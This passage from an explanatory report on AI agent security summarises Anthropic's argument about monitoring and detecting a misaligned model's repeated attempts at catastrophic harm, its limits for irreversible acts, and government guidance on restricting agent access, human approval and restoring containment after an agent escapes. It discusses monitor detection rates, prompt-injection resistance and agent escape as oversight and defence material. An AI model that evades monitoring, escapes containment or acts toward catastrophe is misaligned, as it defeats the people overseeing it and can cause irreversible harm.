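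The rest of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably have to act many times to cause a catastrophe, that many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and respond. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of attempts are monitored and each monitored attempt has a 30% chance of detection. Each attempt has a 24% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts is 94%.

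That reasoning works well for gradual harm that Anthropic can reverse. It works much less well for a single irreversible act, which would have a 24% chance of being detected, and detection might come too late. Anthropic addresses irreversible harms in a separate argument, and thinks it would probably stop them in time.

In the worst case, a model would have a hidden fault that affects nearly everything it does. Anthropic is only somewhat confident that it could contain the resulting harm, so it relies more on such a fault being unlikely. It therefore depends on a judgment about the model's character for much of the protection that a barrier would otherwise provide.

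The evidence for that judgment is useful but indirect. The summary's author finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy" and reports that the break-in at Hugging Face reduced Anthropic's confidence in one of them. A model's good behaviour is a reason to expect it will seldom test its barriers. But when the possible damage is catastrophic, the chance of failure has to be extremely small, and a record of good behaviour can't establish that it is. Anthropic's engineering advice is to design containment first and then steer the model's behaviour.

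### What governments advise

The six-agency guidance, published in May 2026, is stricter than Anthropic's. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. As described, neither the laptop with cloud credentials nor the browser agent would qualify. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature.

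They accept that limits can be relaxed, but recommend starting with restricted access, widening it in stages, and testing continuously to decide when to go further or pull back. They also accept some review by models, and suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well, and they list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as actions for human review. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's review.

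Auto mode fits this advice only partly. Anthropic writes the classifier's rules, but a model decides whether an action falls under them, and auto mode can open a network connection without asking anyone. The agencies' caution is justified for government departments and power companies, which are among their intended readers, because the damage could be very large. For a developer working in a container, requiring a person to approve each connection would add little and could bring back approval fatigue. The agencies sensibly give no attack success rate at which a limit becomes unnecessary, since the right rate depends on how much damage an attack could do.

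NIST has mostly been collecting views and developing practices. In January 2026 it asked for ways to constrain and monitor agents' access (NIST, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended combining fixed controls with defences that use reasoning. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that the most recommended combination was minimal access, isolation and control while the agent runs. One filing said a model's refusal should not count as a control at all, citing the success of adaptive attacks.

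A model that obeys far fewer prompt injections reduces the expected loss, so trained resistance can be a reason to relax some limits, but not limits on actions where a single successful injection would be intolerable.

The US government's newest guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), concentrates on what to do after a failure. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include shutting down unwanted activity, checking that monitors work, and verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. A company following that last practice would repair its containment after an agent escaped and before restarting the agent, even if a newer model had scored better on resistance to manipulation.
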